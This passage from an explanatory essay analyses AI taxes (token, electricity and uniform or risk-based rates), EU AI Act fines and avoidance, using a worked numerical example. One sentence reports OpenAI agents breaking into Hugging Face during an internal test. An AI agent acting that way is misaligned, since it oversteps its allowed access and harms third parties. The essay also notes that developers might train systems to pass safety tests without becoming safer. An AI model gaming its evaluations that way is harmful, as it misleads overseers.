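The bill would also give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. An AI developer that is now part of a rich technology company would lose access to that company's assets, so liability might deter it less.

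### Taxes on tokens and electricity

AI companies measure customers' use of their models in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for taxing tokens through a surcharge that the seller would add to each use of a model. The tax is meant to reduce the economic risks of AI, including lower living standards and the loss of tax revenue from workers.

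Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, proposed a 35% token tax. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* reports the fund's estimate that the tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. If the 35% applied to what customers pay, they would have to spend about $1.7 trillion to generate that much revenue. Under the proposal, the government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to citizens. Bridgewater also argues that work done by AI should not have a tax advantage over work done by people.

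By October 2026, Bridgewater had discussed its ideas informally with policymakers from both parties. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax” to Fund Citizen Equity Stakes* (2026) reports criticism that AI use may be hard to meter for tax purposes and that buying shares with public money might amount to further government support for the industry.

Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes an August 2026 discussion by its executives of how to reduce the risk of "catastrophic safety accidents". The token tax has a different purpose. According to Hedgeweek, the firm's main safety proposals are closer supervision of companies with more than about 5% of US or global AI computing capacity, and regular government interviews with laboratory staff.

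In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill to tax AI tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, which adds that Bill Gates favours taxing tokens. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes Casar's bill as a way to fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment.

Unlike a profit tax, a token tax would reduce *x* in the running example, if *x* stands for use. With revenue of 12*x* and costs of 6*x*², a 35% tax on revenue costs the developer 4.2 per unit. The developer then chooses *x* = 0.65, which gives a social value of 1.37 out of a possible 1.5. A tax meant for redistribution can therefore unintentionally bring use closer to the socially best level.

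A token tax helps less where danger does not depend on sales. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so there was no sale to tax. A token tax could even discourage precautions, because a developer that has a second model check each answer for signs of misuse would pay more tax if the checking were also taxed.

A tax on data centres' electricity would cover training and internal tests as well as sales. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first such tax in the United States. They discuss such taxes mainly as a response to higher household bills and strain on the grid. The tax would add the same cost to a kilowatt-hour whether a developer used it to make a model more capable or to test it for dangers.

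A badly designed electricity charge can make it harder for AI developers to slow down. In Ohio, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for unused power lines, but a developer that paused training would save little of the charge.

### One rate for safe and dangerous developers

The largest weakness of all these taxes is that a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size owe the same amount. Under a uniform tax of 6 per unit, the two developers from the first section, with risks of 0.03*x* and 0.09*x*, both choose *x* = 0.5. The socially best choices are 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the uniform tax lowers their combined social value from 3.75 to 3.0.

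Under laissez-faire, the combined value is zero. A uniform tax still achieves four fifths of the possible gain here because danger rises with *x*, though at different rates. The government could gain the remaining fifth by finding out which developer is which.

Faivre and Cen suggest that firms could owe less tax if their systems do well on public safety tests. In the example, the government could charge 3 per unit to developers that pass a test and 9 to the rest. If the test correctly separated the two developers, each would choose its best level. But passing would be worth 3, or $3 billion, to the riskier developer, which gives it a strong incentive to train its system to pass without making it safer, as Faivre and Cen warn firms may do. If it succeeded, it would choose a level of 0.75, and the combined social value would be lower than under the uniform tax.

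| Rule | Safer developer's *x* | Riskier developer's *x* | Combined social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire, or a tax on profits alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token tax of 35% of revenue | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.73 |
| Uniform tax of 6 per unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Rates of 3 and 9, with a reliable test | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Rates of 3 and 9, but both pass the test | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

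Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, or that refuses to give it information or access to a model.

These fines punish breaches of the rules, whether or not harm occurs. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about the same threshold as in Sanders's bill. Providers of more dangerous models therefore have more duties, and the Commission must consider the gravity of a breach when it sets a fine. But a provider that follows the rules owes no fine, even if it releases a dangerous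 model.

The cap depends on the provider's size, which may have little to do with the danger. In the running example, a developer at *x* = 1 with revenue of 12 could owe a fine of at most 0.36, while the precautions from the first section would cost it 1. If the rules required those precautions, the developer would save money by ignoring the rules and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. A company with the same AI system, but whose other businesses brought its turnover to 400, could owe up to 12 and would take the precautions if it expected the maximum fine.

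The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. If a quarter of the developer's earnings came from the EU, losing them would cost it 1.5, which is more than the precautions cost. The threat of losing a large market may therefore give the developer a stronger reason to take precautions than the fine does.

Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could fine these providers only from 2 August 2026, so it has not yet had time to establish a consistent approach to fines. Providers therefore cannot use past cases to predict the fine for a given breach.

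A fine differs from a tax in that paying it does not make the conduct lawful. Faivre and Cen discuss the worry that firms will treat a tax as the price of causing harm, or even as a moral licence to do so. In the running example, a developer that pays 6 per unit and stops at 0.5 is doing what society wants, so this is not a concern. The worry is more serious if the rate is too low, or if no payment can make up for the harm. Faivre and Cen think that taxes may be wrong in principle for some rights violations, such as discrimination. Firms can also come to treat a fine as a price if it is capped at a low amount.

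| Measure | What it falls on | Rate | Main purpose | Status in October 2026 | Amount rises with danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suggestions | Profits, capital gains, AI returns, automated labour | None reported | Replace taxes on wages | Company proposal | No |
| Sanders's levy | Shares of large AI companies | 50% | Public ownership and income | Bill | No, though the public would gain votes |
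| Bridgewater's token tax | AI use | 35% | Give citizens shares | Informal talks | Only if danger rises with use |
| Casar's token tax | AI use | Not reported | Fund jobs | Bill | Only if danger rises with use |
| Virginia's tax | Data centres' electricity | Not reported | Not reported | Approved by lawmakers | Only if danger rises with computing |
| EU fines | Breaches by model providers | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforce the AI Act | In force | Partly, through duties and the gravity of a breach |

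### Reasons to tax AI anyway

A tax that does little for safety may still be a good way to raise money. Governments depend heavily on taxing work. City AM notes that in Britain, income tax and national insurance bring in almost half of all tax receipts, corporation tax about 11% and capital gains tax about 4%. If AI replaced many workers, revenue from taxing work would fall just as more people needed support.

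Some supporters also see a tax as compensation. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues for taking shares in AI companies partly because these companies trained their models on the public's work and data, often without consent. Public ownership would return some of the resulting profit to the public, and regular payments would give workers more bargaining power.

Spending some of the revenue on inspectors and tests could improve safety. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million in 2026 for AI research at NIST, the US standards agency, including up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By comparison, 0.1% of Bridgewater's projected $600 billion would be $600 million. In the example with two developers, it would be worth spending up to $750 million to learn which was riskier and tax each at the right rate.

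However, raising revenue and slowing AI down can conflict. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money, and one that raises a lot probably does little to slow AI. In the running example, a tax of *t* per unit raises *t*(1 − *t*/12), which peaks at 3 when the rate is 6. The right rate is 9 for the riskier developer, which raises only 2.25, and 3 for the safer one. If finance ministers set a single rate to raise the most money, they would undercharge the riskier developer and overcharge the safer one.

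The Tax Policy Center also objects that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A hospital using a model to read scans would pay the same rate as someone using it to produce spam.

Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. A tax could therefore become law even if a bill creating a licensing scheme or a new regulator lacked the votes to pass.

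### Moving, restructuring and relabelling

Critics quoted by The Center Square say that Sanders's levy would drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would in many cases still treat an American AI company as American for tax purposes after it merged into a foreign one, for example if its former shareholders held more than half of the new company. The rule would not stop researchers and investors from starting their next company in another country.

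A tax collected when customers buy AI services is harder to escape by moving, and Faivre and Cen note that many governments already tax digital services this way. Customers could still avoid it by running AI models themselves, so the government could also tax data centres, including those that companies build for their own use. Neither tax would easily cover a small business running a freely available model on its own computers.

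The choice of tax unit can also create loopholes. If the government charged a fixed amount per token, a developer could redesign its models to fit more text into each token. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this problem, but a company that sold AI as part of a larger software package could claim that most of the price was for the other software.

Thresholds create sudden jumps in what a company owes. Under Sanders's bill, a company would owe nothing with AI receipts of $199 million, but half its shares with $201 million. A company just below the threshold would have good reason to turn down new customers. It could not avoid the threshold by splitting in two, because the bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control. A developer could also stay below the bill's training threshold by using slightly less than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. The bill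 requires the Treasury to adjust this figure each year as training methods improve, but a model just below the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it.

Faivre and Cen expect large AI companies to lobby for exemptions that shift the cost of a tax to smaller firms, and to be better organised than the workers and residents who would benefit from the tax.

Deciding which firms and products count as AI is difficult. Faivre and Cen consider letting the government tax all of a company's data-centre activity if the company markets a product as AI. This would discourage companies from exaggerating how much AI they use, but a company with a dangerous system could lower its tax bill by calling the system ordinary software.
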